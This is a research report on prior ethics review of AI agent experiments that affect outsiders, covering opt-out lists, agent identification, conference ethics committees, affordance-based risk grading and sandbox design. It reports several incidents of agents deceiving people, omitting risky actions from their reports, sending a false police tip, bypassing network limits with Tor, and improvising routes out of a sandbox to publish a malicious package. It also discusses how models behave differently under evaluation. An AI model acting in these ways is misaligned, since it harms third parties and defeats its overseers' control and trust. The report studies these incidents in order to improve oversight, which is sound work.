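Most organisations that scan the internet keep their own opt-out lists. Georgia Tech's *Opt-Out Page* lets network owners leave the university's scans by emailing it a range of IP addresses, but they have to contact other organisations separately. If dozens of research groups sent out agents, a charity would likewise have to contact each group. With one shared list, it could opt out once. Research teams could load that list into their mail systems before an experiment, so some people could refuse before the first contact.

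Scanning organisations have found opt-out lists awkward to run. Internet addresses change hands, so an old request may not reflect what the current owner wants. The Internet Census Group removes people for six months, then expects them to ask again. Someone can also file a request for a network they don't own. Microsoft asks for information to verify ownership, but Kasama and colleagues found only seven scanners that confirmed a request came from a legitimate administrator. The 2024 retrospective expresses doubt that researchers should share their lists at all.

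Opt-outs would be easier to manage with agents in some ways. People keep an email address for longer than most machines keep an IP address, and a team can verify an opt-out request by sending a confirmation to that address. But a shared list of inboxes would contain personal data and be useful to spammers. It would also leave out anyone who didn't know about it, which at first would be nearly everyone.

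### How an agent can identify itself

Browsers and other programs send a short text called a user-agent string with each web request, which identifies the software to the website. A research team could put the agent's name and the address of its contact page there. This is easy to do, but the string is also easy to fake. An agent that operates an ordinary browser will send that browser's usual string unless someone changes it, so its requests may look like a human visitor's.

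Websites can use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that automated visitors shouldn't fetch, but compliance is voluntary. The file suits programs that copy pages, and has no standard way to let an agent read a site while forbidding it to message anyone through it. Inboxes have no equivalent file. Internet scanning had the same problem in 2013, when the ZMap team proposed a "do-not-scan" signal because machine owners had no way to announce that they didn't want probes.

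Signed requests, which the IETF is developing for agents, would be harder to fake. The operator keeps a secret digital key and publishes a matching public one. Software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A stranger could copy the agent's name but couldn't produce the signature. The signature only identifies the operator, though, and the agent may still do harm.

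Chan and colleagues propose going further and linking an agent, or its actions, to a person or company that can answer for them. They compare this to a car's number plate. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary. They also suggest an agent ID, a record for a specific agent that could include verified claims, such as which tools it can use. The owner of a wiki could then check whether a visiting agent was meant to have read-only access. But IDs work only if the other party recognises them, and a small wiki is unlikely to have the software.

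Researchers can't assume that a commercial agent will identify itself as an AI. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, report that the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty deployed agents, found that claims about safety and ethics were often abstract and lacked evidence. A general promise of transparency doesn't establish whether an agent will tell a shopkeeper that it is an AI. Pallikala and Hariprasad propose sandboxed tests that score agents on whether they disclose their identity to simulated third parties. They haven't yet scored any agents this way, but a research team could run a simple version of the test before putting its agent online.

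### When the agent drops its label

Unlike a scanning probe, an agent might decide to remove its label. It could open a new email account, switch browsers or deny being an AI, as GPT-4 did to the TaskRabbit worker. Chan and colleagues warn that identifying information attached to content can be stripped out.

The label is therefore safer outside the agent's control. A team could route all the agent's web traffic through a team-run gateway that adds the signature to each request and blocks every other route out. The team's mail server could add a notice to each message after the agent writes it. The agent could still lie in the body of the email, but the recipient would at least see that the notice contradicts it.

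Looking up the sending address, as RFC 9511 suggests, doesn't need the agent's cooperation. A laboratory could publish a contact file for all the addresses its experiments use, including those of sandboxes it believes are offline. If a sandbox leaked, anyone who received its traffic could then find out whom to call. Nobody could do that after the attempts on Canada's national archives. The lookup wouldn't work once an agent was running code on somebody else's server, as in the Hugging Face attack.

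### Where the comparison fails

Opting out works for scanning because the first contact barely affects the recipient. The owner of a machine can receive a 40-byte packet, complain and never receive another. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police did its harm on first contact, so an invitation to opt out of future tips would have come too late.

Researchers who scan the internet also know in advance what they will send. The 2013 team could work out the burden on each network before it started because every recipient got essentially the same packet. An agent, by contrast, may ask one charity a polite question and tell the next that a competitor has endorsed its product. The contact page can describe what the researchers intended, which may differ from the message the recipient has to deal with.

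Identifying the sender doesn't make an unwanted message welcome, as the AI Village found when it emailed Rob Pike. Identification does more to help people complain about such messages than to prevent them.

Identification can also spoil the research. For scanning, the loss is usually small. Durumeric and colleagues report that blocking hides less than 5% of services even from the scanners that networks block most. Research with agents could lose much more, because a site that bans agents may turn a labelled one away at once, and people may write differently to a machine. A team that measures how websites treat automated visitors could put the label in the records for its network address rather than in the request, so that a site's owner can still trace the visit. This wouldn't be enough for an experiment on people, since hardly anyone looks up the network address behind an email.

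### Which experiments the norms can cover

The norms are probably enough when an agent reads public pages slowly, through a gateway that labels its requests and blocks any other activity. Such an agent behaves much like a scanner, and a site owner who objects can easily stop the visits. Even then, the team should consider whether its results could expose someone, as a list of Tor bridges would.

The restaurant team could come close to this with its emails. It could write the question about nut allergies itself, send every restaurant the same clearly labeled text, and let the agent write only to those that answer. The first message would then be as predictable as a probe, and restaurants that ignored it would get no further emails. A person could approve the agent's replies until the team knew what it tended to say.

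The identification and opt-out norms aren't enough when an agent chooses its own recipients and composes the first message, or when a single action could do serious harm, such as submitting code, placing an order or making an accusation. Somebody then has to restrict or check the action beforehand. The norms also can't cover an experiment that depends on people not knowing they are dealing with an AI, because the identification norm requires telling them. The Menlo Report would allow such concealment only under conditions that a review board has to judge.

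## Does conference ethics review act as the gate in practice?

University boards decided that neither Encore nor the Linux experiment needed a full review. The next people who can object are often conference reviewers, because computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences. A conference can reject a paper because of how its authors treated outsiders, whether or not those outsiders counted as human subjects. Researchers who know this may design their experiments more carefully.

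### From a reviewer's flag to the chairs' decision

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied the four leading computer security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, CCS and NDSS. They read 99 calls for papers, where conferences announce their rules, and interviewed 20 researchers, ten of whom had chaired a programme, a subject track or an ethics committee.

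Authors submit a finished paper, sometimes with an ethics statement. Reviewers judging the science flag any possible ethical problem they see on the review form. One or two members of the conference's research ethics committee then read the paper and question the authors. The committee makes a recommendation, but the programme chairs, who run paper selection, make the final decision. CCS has no such committee and leaves ethical concerns to the chairs of its subject tracks.

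The chairs can accept the paper, reject it, or require changes before accepting it. At USENIX Security, those changes may be clarifications or a fuller discussion of the study's limitations. Chairs have occasionally published a paper with a statement attached, as SIGCOMM did with Encore. Required changes can lead to a more honest account of the experiment, but any emails the agent wrote have already been sent by then.

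An ethics committee also depends on reviewers to notice problems. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees worried that reviewers focused on the technical work would miss them, and one suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Another said the worst problems come in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. A paper about an agent with a browser could easily fall into that group, because the experiment looks like a software test.

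### The rules for 2026

The table compares the current rules of the Internet Measurement Conference (IMC) with those of USENIX Security.

| Question | ACM IMC | USENIX |
|---|---|---|
| What must authors state? | An ethics appendix, which can be a single sentence if the work raises no issues | An ethics appendix of up to one page, normally analysing the effects on everyone the work may touch |
| Is IRB approval enough? | No. Authors of human-subjects studies must submit the form they gave their board, and the committee still makes its own judgment | No. Boards may not know the field's norms, so authors must do their own analysis |
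| Does harm to people who aren't subjects count? | Yes | Yes, and so does harm to companies |
| Can ethics alone sink a paper? | Yes, for instance if the authors found a security flaw and didn't report it to the developer | Yes, even if the authors describe the harm openly and try to repair it |

The other security conferences ask for less paperwork. Hantke and colleagues report that by 2025, USENIX Security was the only one of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. The IEEE symposium has an ethics committee and refers authors to the Menlo Report. For 2026, CCS doesn't strictly require IRB approval, but it asks authors to consider ethical issues beyond those a board would ask about. Several of the interviewees preferred a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, because authors find standard questions easier than an essay.

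Any of these rules would make it easier than the Common Rule does to take into account the maintainer whom AISI's agent pressured. USENIX's passage on experiments with live systems fits agents closely. Researchers must consider the burden on the service, including human effort, and the effects on its ordinary users. They should look for other methods, even harder ones, and make the experiment smaller where they can. They may not justify it merely by citing someone else's similar experiment. The restaurant team would therefore have to explain why its agent needed to contact 200 real restaurants instead of 50, or instead of volunteers. If the agent hid that it was an AI, the team would normally have to tell the restaurants afterwards.

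USENIX also distinguishes between harms the researchers didn't expect and harms they foresaw. A team that discovers an unexpected harm should admit it, document it and describe how it has remedied it. Under the same guidelines, it is unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others might avoid it. The distinction is sensible, but a team could exploit it by not considering possible harms carefully beforehand. Reviewers of agent papers can reply that, after the incidents of 2026, a team that gives an agent an open internet connection can hardly claim it didn't expect the agent to contact a stranger.

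ACM IMC does have some influence over experiments before they are run. If a study has human subjects, the researchers' IRB must approve it before the research takes place, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Researchers without access to a board must explain how their methods meet the same ethical principles. But the requirement applies only to studies with human subjects, and most of the people whom agents troubled in 2026 probably weren't subjects.

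### What changed after the Linux study

When the IEEE symposium accepted the University of Minnesota's paper on deceiving the Linux developers, it had an ethics policy but no group responsible for applying it. Its call for papers had mentioned ethics since 2017. In 2022 the symposium set up a research ethics committee, and its call for papers mentioned the Menlo Report for the first time, ten years after the report came out. USENIX Security also set up a committee that year. Its first members were 15 experienced reviewers from different fields, who dealt with the papers that other reviewers had flagged. NDSS has since created a committee too.

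Researchers disagree about how much of this the Linux affair caused. Nine of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees brought it up as a reason for the field's greater sensitivity, more than mentioned any other paper. One senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change that was coming anyway. Conferences had also grown too large for their old methods. In the 2000s a whole programme committee could meet in one room and discuss every submission, including its ethics, but submissions have more than doubled since 2020 alone.

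An ethics committee might well have stopped the Linux paper, and under today's USENIX rules the university board's exemption letter wouldn't have been enough to clear it. But no committee could have protected the maintainers, because they had received the flawed code before the paper came up for review.

### An audit after the runs

Peer review did improve at least one agent study. *Agent Meltdowns* covers 2,000 agent runs with simulated faults. In 1,297 of them (65%), the agent did something the researchers rated medium or high risk. Agents left about half of this behaviour out of their reports to the user.

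Peer reviewers prompted the team to check where the misbehaving agents had gone online, and the team found no unauthorised contact with third parties. Without the reviewers' question, readers would have had to take that on trust. But the check came after the runs, so if an agent had broken into somebody's server, the team would have identified the victim only after the damage was done.

The team's own precautions did more to protect outsiders. The agents' email tool only simulated sending messages, and the researchers' homepages that agents had to visit were copies inside the test environment. These precautions were needed. Among agents running on GPT-5, *Agent Meltdowns* counts 192 instances of risky "third-party outreach", a category that covers messages to outsiders and preparations for them. One agent that couldn't download a dataset found the site owner's email address in the owner's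 résumé and wrote to ask for a copy of the data. If the email tool had worked, the owner would have received the request.

The worst incident happened while the team was still setting up the study. An agent running on GPT-5.2 was looking for a file that didn't exist on a researcher's website, and it read every text file it could find in the researcher's public code on GitHub. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter escalated to university administrators and campus security. The team dropped the website from the study and tightened its setup. Conference review couldn't have helped, because there was no paper to review yet. Someone who reviewed the plan beforehand might have asked why a trial run needed a real person's website.

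### How many papers reported a review

Conferences can also enforce prior review indirectly, by requiring authors to show they had it. Machine-learning conferences did not do this consistently a few years ago. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) counted papers that had collected data from people and checked what they reported.

At NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, 304 papers involved human participants, and 163 of them (54%) reported an independent ethics review. At AAAI, another large AI conference, only 53 of 534 such papers (10%) did so between 2021 and 2023. Fourteen of the AAAI papers mentioned getting participants' consent.

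Some of the other studies may have gone through a review that they didn't mention. Some may have used paid workers to label data, and AI researchers disagree about whether such workers are research participants. The figures are several years old and don't show how NeurIPS handles papers today. Still, NeurIPS published 141 papers that didn't report a review, although other fields treat review as indispensable for this kind of study. McKee counted people who gave information to researchers. Authors would find it even easier to leave out a charity that gets an unwanted email from an agent.

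### Does the threat of rejection work in advance?

A conference can protect people before an experiment only by changing what researchers decide to do. It is reasonable to think it can. Academic careers depend on publishing at the best conferences, and the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed generally considered the right to reject papers essential. One former chair argued that if no paper ever failed on ethics, people inclined to behave badly would have no reason to stop. A senior researcher said that some studies possible 15 years ago would be impossible now. An author who had written an ethics section for USENIX Security in 2025 said it had taken more thought than for any other conference, and that it now served as a starting point for new papers.

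People whose work never goes before a committee may also learn from published ethics sections. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, researchers said they got more practical help from mentors, supervisors and the ethics sections of leading papers than from formal guidelines like the Menlo Report. For example, a doctoral student planning an agent experiment could learn from a good section how to limit the agent's email. But the same researchers complained that many of these sections were inconsistent or written for show.

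These are opinions from people who agreed to spend about an hour talking about ethics. Nobody has counted the experiments that researchers changed or abandoned because they expected a conference to object. The available numbers measure ethics-related vocabulary, which appeared in 22% of papers at the four security conferences by 2024, up from almost none in the late 2000s. That increase could reflect more careful research or more papers on topics where authors have always discussed ethics.

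Rejections are not a good measure either. When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. This gave researchers a much stronger incentive to include the section than to treat strangers well. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section.

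Researchers must also be able to predict the rules, which is currently difficult. Half of the interviewees noted that conferences change their guidelines from year to year, so a year-long experiment may face rules that didn't exist when it started. Conferences also disagree. One interviewee had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Authors who expect such disagreement can submit a rejected paper to another conference.

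Asking a committee for advice before starting a study would solve the problem of timing. Three junior researchers wanted this, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. Two senior researchers recalled an earlier service of this kind that closed because hardly anyone used it. That is discouraging, since the people who most need advice may be the least likely to ask for it. Hantke and colleagues recommend a body shared by all the conferences that could advise on difficult studies during the design stage. They also mention an earlier proposal by Dirksen and colleagues for "Federated Review Boards" that would review research at an early stage. Either would be closer to a real gate than the present committees, but somebody would have to pay for the reviewers' time.

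Stricter rejection could lead to more harm, because researchers who don't hear about an experiment that went wrong may repeat it. This matters for agents because much of what researchers know about how agents treat strangers comes from organisations that admitted their mistakes. On the other hand, publishing such a paper with a disapproving note may suggest that good results excuse bad methods. Readers may also miss the note, because many read the version that the authors posted online. I'm inclined to think that whether to reject a paper should depend on how much harm the experiment did.

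Others can learn from an accident reported by a team that took reasonable care, but a team should not benefit from knowingly imposing the risk on strangers.

### Experiments that no conference sees

Most of the best-known agent experiments didn't need a conference's approval to reach the public. The AI Village publishes its findings on its own website, as Anthropic did with Project Vend. AISI described its July test in an incident report. The tests that Irregular, OpenAI and Trajectory Labs ran became public because something went wrong. Peer reviewers never saw the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment, though they did review *Agent Meltdowns*. A conference that considers the App Store experiment or *Agents of Chaos* will be judging an experiment that has already ended.

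Even authors who want a conference's approval can publish without it. Both ACM IMC and USENIX let authors post a paper online while it is under review. If the paper is rejected, the authors lose prestige, but anyone can still read and cite their results. That loss may matter a great deal to a doctoral student looking for a job, but it matters much less to an AI company, which can draw far more attention with a post on its own site.

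Conferences could extend the Internet Measurement Conference's rule on human subjects to AI agent experiments, requiring authors to show that someone outside the team had approved the plan before an agent got live access. University researchers who hoped to publish would then have to arrange a review before starting. The rule would not affect companies and institutes that never submit their experiments to conferences, and they ran most of the tests that harmed outsiders in 2026.

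## How can affordances be graded so that review falls on the riskier experiments?

A university or conference that required outside approval before an agent got live access would have to specify which kinds of access count. On an application form, "internet access" could describe an agent that reads an online encyclopedia or one that opens accounts under false names. If any internet access triggered review, the committee would receive both applications, and it would either spend most of its time on low-risk experiments or start approving applications without reading them closely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue more generally, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, that holding very different agents to identical standards creates "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps".

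A university could avoid both problems by grading each experiment on the harm that its set-up allows.

### Three scales

The scales below are this report's own illustration, not a published standard. They cover whether anyone can undo what the agent does, how many outsiders it can contact, and what could happen to people who aren't part of the experiment.

| Score | Reversibility | Reach | Effect on third parties |
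|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A draft that the team can delete | One party that has agreed to take part | None |
| 1 | A purchase that the shop will refund | A named few, on a fixed list | Lost attention or money |
| 2 | A sent email | Anyone online | Damaged reputation |
| 3 | A police report | (no fourth step) | Danger to someone's safety |

Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects, which can outlast the action. A case in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), shows that this is easy to miss. Dayos, an automation company, used an agent for internal IT requests. The company first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check every step. The agent handled 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer.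 Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent did not handle the last 10%, such as security changes.

Dayos put requests for access to its systems in the first group because it considered them fully reversible, and relied on an audit every two weeks to catch errors. But if the agent gives the wrong employee access to salary records, the company can't undo the disclosure by withdrawing her access.

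The team can apologise for an agent's email, but the recipient has already read it and may have acted on it. A scale of reversibility can place an email between a refund and a police report, whereas the EU's condition on reversibility is yes-or-no. The police report scores highest because an officer may question somebody before the team's correction arrives.

Reach counts only the people and systems the agent can contact. Harm that this contact causes to others belongs under effect. Two hundred restaurants are more than "few" usually means, but they fit the middle step if the researchers chose them and the agent can't add any. Someone can then read the list and remove a restaurant that has just closed because of a death in the family.

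The ranking of effects is approximate. A small supplier that loses a month's income suffers more than a restaurant that gets one odd review, so a committee could rank a large financial loss one step higher.

Researchers should score the worst action that the set-up allows, not the one they expect. An agent with an ordinary inbox scores 3 for reversibility even if its task is to order stationery, because nothing stops it from writing to the police.

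### Limits and warning signs

A technical limit can lower a score by making an action impossible. If a gateway lets the agent fetch pages but blocks forms and uploads, the agent can't submit a false police tip. A spending limit caps how much money the agent can lose or waste, but it doesn't prevent free actions, which included most of the harmful ones in 2026.

An instruction to the agent shouldn't lower an affordance's risk score. IMDA recommends that organisations enforce human approval through the system itself where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. The AI Village's agents have to ask before they contact strangers, but an agent that ignored the rule could still send the message. Email access should score lower if the mail server holds each message until a person releases it.

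Approvers also have to think about what they are approving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn that people who lose interest may rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times would show, for example, that someone who approved 300 emails in 15 minutes spent an average of three seconds on each.

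Some features leave the worst possible action unchanged but make it likelier or let the agent repeat it. Three of them are easy to check before an experiment:

- the developer's safeguards are off
- the run is too long for anyone to read everything the agent sends
- there are more agents than the team can follow

Each could move an experiment up one level of review. IMDA's framework similarly separates factors that affect the severity of harm, such as reversibility, from those that affect its probability, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. It lists access to external systems under both, because an agent can damage an outside system or pick up hostile instructions from it.

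Since nobody counts the uneventful runs, it makes sense to base the grade mainly on how severe the harm could be, and then adjust it for how likely the harm is.

### What the published schemes measure

AISI and METR have both built tools for containing agents during experiments. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the agent can access over the network. The network axis comes closest to measuring reach, but none of the axes measures the effects on people outside the experiment. AISI wrote that its main concern at the time was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. The toolkit leaves each decision to the technical leads and the senior staff responsible for the evaluation.

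METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings, "standard" and "strict". Both start without internet access. At the strict level, the sandbox has fewer privileges and a stronger barrier between the agent's code and the machine, and the agent can reach only what the researcher allows. But the researcher may allow the whole internet, so a review form that recorded "strict isolation" could describe an agent that can contact anyone online. METR acknowledges that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does."

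In METR's strict setting, the software won't start a task if its files request internet access that the researcher hasn't granted. This check would be useful to reviewers. In Irregular's tests, the plan described an offline exercise but the machines were online, and a check like this might have exposed the mismatch before an agent did.

Feng and colleagues instead grade how far an agent is designed to act without its user. At their lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver of important steps, and finally an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. They treat this as a design choice, separate from the agent's abilities and surroundings. An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with many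 tools might stop often to ask the user.

Autonomy matters to a reviewer because a supervised agent is less likely to surprise anyone. But Feng and colleagues' five levels describe how an agent relates to its user, and the person at risk in a field experiment is usually someone else. An email that a distracted user approved looks the same to its recipient as one that nobody checked before it was sent. Feng and colleagues also suggest that developers may have good reason to build fully autonomous agents for a closed environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

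Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars and profile four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. Because they rate each dimension separately, a profile can show that a program plays a board game without guidance but affects nothing beyond the game. They intend the framework to inform developers, policymakers and the public about agents of every kind, and they don't specify which experiments a committee should review.

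IMDA's framework covers more of what a review needs than the others do. It distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox from those that can use internal or external systems, and read access from write access. But it is written for organisations that deploy agents, and it lets them decide how much each factor matters. A company can also weigh the risks against its own benefits, and it could lose customers if its agent causes harm. The people a research agent contacts may have no similar way to put pressure on the university.

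### Five experiments, graded

Suppose a university bases review on the highest of the three scores. A score of 0 or 1 means no review, 2 means self-certification and 3 means full review by a committee. In self-certification, researchers file their scores and safeguards before they start but don't need approval. The table, also this report's own illustration, applies the rule to five invented experiments.

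| Experiment | Reversibility | Reach | Effect | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent looks up train times through a gateway that only lets it fetch pages from one timetable site | 0 | 1 | 0 | None | No review |
| An agent attacks copies of real software in a sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | Up one level: hacking filters off | Self-certification |
| An agent sends a fixed, labelled question about nut allergies to 200 listed restaurants, and a person must release any further message | 2 | 1 | 1 | None | Self-certification |
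| An agent submits marked test tips to a police department that has agreed to receive them | 2 | 0 | 3 | None | Full review |
| An agent runs a shop with a card, an inbox and an unrestricted browser | 3 | 2 | 3 | None | Full review |

The police experiment rates as low-risk on some scales and riskier on others. The agent can contact only one organisation, a police department that has consented and can tell its officers to disregard a tip. But an officer who misses that notice might stop a passer-by who fits the description and hasn't agreed to take part in the experiment.

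Adding the scores would hide this danger. The police experiment would total 5, but so would a version of the restaurant study in which the agent looked for recipients anywhere online, because its reach score would rise to 2. If the highest score is used instead, the police tips go to the committee and the allergy question needs only self-certification. That seems right, because the department's consent does not protect the passer-by.

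The highest score also has a weakness, because it ignores moderate scores that add up. An experiment in which the agent questions 200 chosen restaurants gets the same grade as one in which it puts the same question to anyone it finds, although the second deserves more attention. A university could use the highest score to set the level of review and the total to decide which self-certified experiments to check afterwards. Some checks would be necessary because researchers have an incentive to score their own work low.

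Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also relies on the highest score. It is meant for companies and public bodies that build their own agents, and it rates each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, reach and "blast radius" (the scale of the potential harm). Any agent with a 3 goes in the top tier, even if its other eleven scores are 1s and its average is therefore about 1.17, well below the 1.5 that marks medium risk. The framework also calculates the average, but this can't change the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already makes the agent at least medium-risk.

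Grading an agent by the worst of its twelve scores puts many agents in the top tier. Liu and colleagues give a 3 to any agent that reaches third-party systems and to any agent with long-term memory. Their scheme would put the timetable agent in the top tier, along with a sandboxed agent that remembers last week's work. A company may accept strict controls on both, but a university that did so would be back to reviewing nearly every experiment. It therefore needs a few scales that directly concern outsiders.

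Even with three scales, every agent with an unrestricted browser would go to full review, including many that only look things up. People who oppose using affordances to trigger review fear this kind of over-review. But a researcher who needs to search the whole web can use a gateway that permits reading and blocks forms, logins and uploads. The experiment would then have no effect on anyone and a reach of 2, so it would need only self-certification. Few students could build such a gateway, so a university that adopted the grading should provide one for everybody.

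### When affordances combine

A form that grades each affordance separately can miss what an agent can do by combining them. An agent blocked from email can still send letters if it has a payment card and a browser, because it can pay an online service to print and post them. An agent with money can also hire people to help it, as when a TaskRabbit worker solved CAPTCHAs for GPT-4.

A reviewer can't check every combination of affordances, since five can combine in 26 ways and ten in 1,013. It is more practical to look at the points where the agent's actions leave the sandbox and ask what could pass through each.

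In its July test, AISI opened the internet connection for downloading tools, which would have looked harmless on a form that covered only the connection's purpose. The agent that invented people on GitHub used the same connection, and it used Tor to bypass some of GitHub's network restrictions. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge.

Under the three scales, an open internet connection for agents that can write as well as read would have scored at least 3 for reversibility, regardless of why AISI wanted it. AISI could have copied the tools into the sandbox or allowed only the sites that host them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "least privilege", which means giving agents only the access they need, first among its ten principles for managing agents. AISI had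 wanted realism, since a human attacker would also have internet access, and it hopes its new network controls can preserve that realism.

Whether agents work together also matters for grading. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member. That rule would miss the combined risk of two low-scoring agents if one can read private files and the other can post to a public page. If the agents can exchange messages, a reviewer should score them as a single agent with all their affordances.

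### When reading becomes writing

An agent with read-only web access can still send information out, because a request for a web page is itself a message. The address can contain almost any text, and the site's owner may be able to read it in the server's log, so an agent could pass on a password by including it in the address. Opening some pages also triggers an action, such as confirming a subscription or cancelling a booking. OpenAI's agents apparently worked out on their own how to go from reading wikis to posting on them.

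An agent in a sandbox may know more than its operators realise. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. If such an agent could also search the web, it could include those details in a query.

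The timetable agent gets a 0 for reversibility because its gateway allows only ordinary page requests to one site. A list of approved sites isn't enough by itself. METR's example list includes PyPI, which distributes Python packages but also lets people open accounts and publish their own. METR's software has a separate setting for the kinds of request an approved site may receive. A reviewer should ask which sites are approved and which kinds of request are allowed.

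A sandbox's rules can also miss web searches that run outside it. Some AI companies offer a search tool that runs on their own servers, so the request never passes through the researcher's network. METR tells its users to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Otherwise, a researcher could in good faith write "sandboxed, no internet" on the form even though her agent can search the web.

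### When the agent obtains more

A set-up's score is reliable only if its limits hold, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around them. Companies consider this when they release models. An Anthropic engineering article says developers can cap an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do, by controlling its environment. It also says Anthropic judged that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too high for release in April 2026. An experiment that gives an agent the same card and browser may therefore need stricter review if it uses a stronger model.

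Last summer's incidents offer one test of the grading. OpenAI planned its July test as an offline exercise, so it would have scored 0 on the three scales. Running it with the hacking filters off would have raised it one level, and using some 1,200 agents would have raised it another, to full review. Irregular's tests of Claude would have needed at least self-certification, which could include a signed check that the sandbox was sealed. This is a weak test, because the warning signs were chosen with these incidents in mind. A committee would learn more by grading a large set of ordinary experiments and comparing the grades with what the agents did.

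A grade also becomes less reliable when the set-up changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment. A developer that changed any of these would have to apply again, though a small change might need only a quick check. A review of live access could work the same way, with each approval limited to a named model. AISI would then have had to regrade its open connection when it replaced earlier models with Mythos 5.

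## Can prior review catch harms that the agent improvises?

Even an approval that names the model, the tools and the limits doesn't specify what the agent will do. The reviewer of a drug trial knows the drug and the dose, and the reviewer of a survey can read the questions. A plan for an agent experiment gives a goal and lists what the agent can do, but the agent chooses its actions after the review. Opponents of review can therefore argue that approval would mean very little, because nobody can list the risks beforehand.

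Mythos 5's publication of a malicious package on PyPI is a good example of a harm the agent improvised. To publish there, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Anthropic recounts that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The plan had described a hacking exercise on an offline machine, and even a very imaginative reviewer wouldn't have predicted that the model might look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

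### Why testing the model first isn't enough

A board could ask researchers to test the model's behaviour before it goes online, but the tests may miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic tested its models before release and says the results gave no indication of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the rules. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can test a model in every possible environment.

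Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. OpenAI adds that models with better test results also tended to do better in use. A reviewer could therefore use tests to compare two models, but not to predict how often either will misbehave.

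Even when a rehearsal uses the same model and tools, a single run can make the model seem safer than it is. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from points in the transcript, the model usually kept attacking.

### What the boards' record shows

Review boards did little to prevent the complaints about Encore, the Linux experiment and Princeton's privacy emails. The boards decided that these studies fell outside their remit, so they didn't examine the risk to outsiders. Zurich's ethics committee gave sound advice on the Reddit study, but the researchers were free to ignore it.

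AISI's July test is stronger evidence for the objection. Its staff were experts in testing agents, yet AISI says they didn't anticipate that an agent would use its internet connection to act against real people.

### Judging the conditions instead

Supporters of review can reply that a reviewer can check safeguards without predicting the agent's actions, just as a fire inspector can check the exits without knowing where a fire will start. AISI (2026) similarly wrote in October that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". In the PyPI case, a reviewer could have prevented everything from the search for a phone number onwards by insisting that someone check whether the machine was really offline.

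A reviewer could ask six questions about any plan:

- Does the experiment need live access?
- Which destinations may the agent reach, and what may it do there?
- Can the agent complete the task within the rules?
- Who watches the run?
- What stops it?
- Whom will the team tell if something goes wrong?

Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access, so the connection in its July test was probably less necessary than it seemed. The Spanish-language site Diario TI recommends introducing access in stages, starting with simulated networks and then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, and a person would have to approve any action that changes something.

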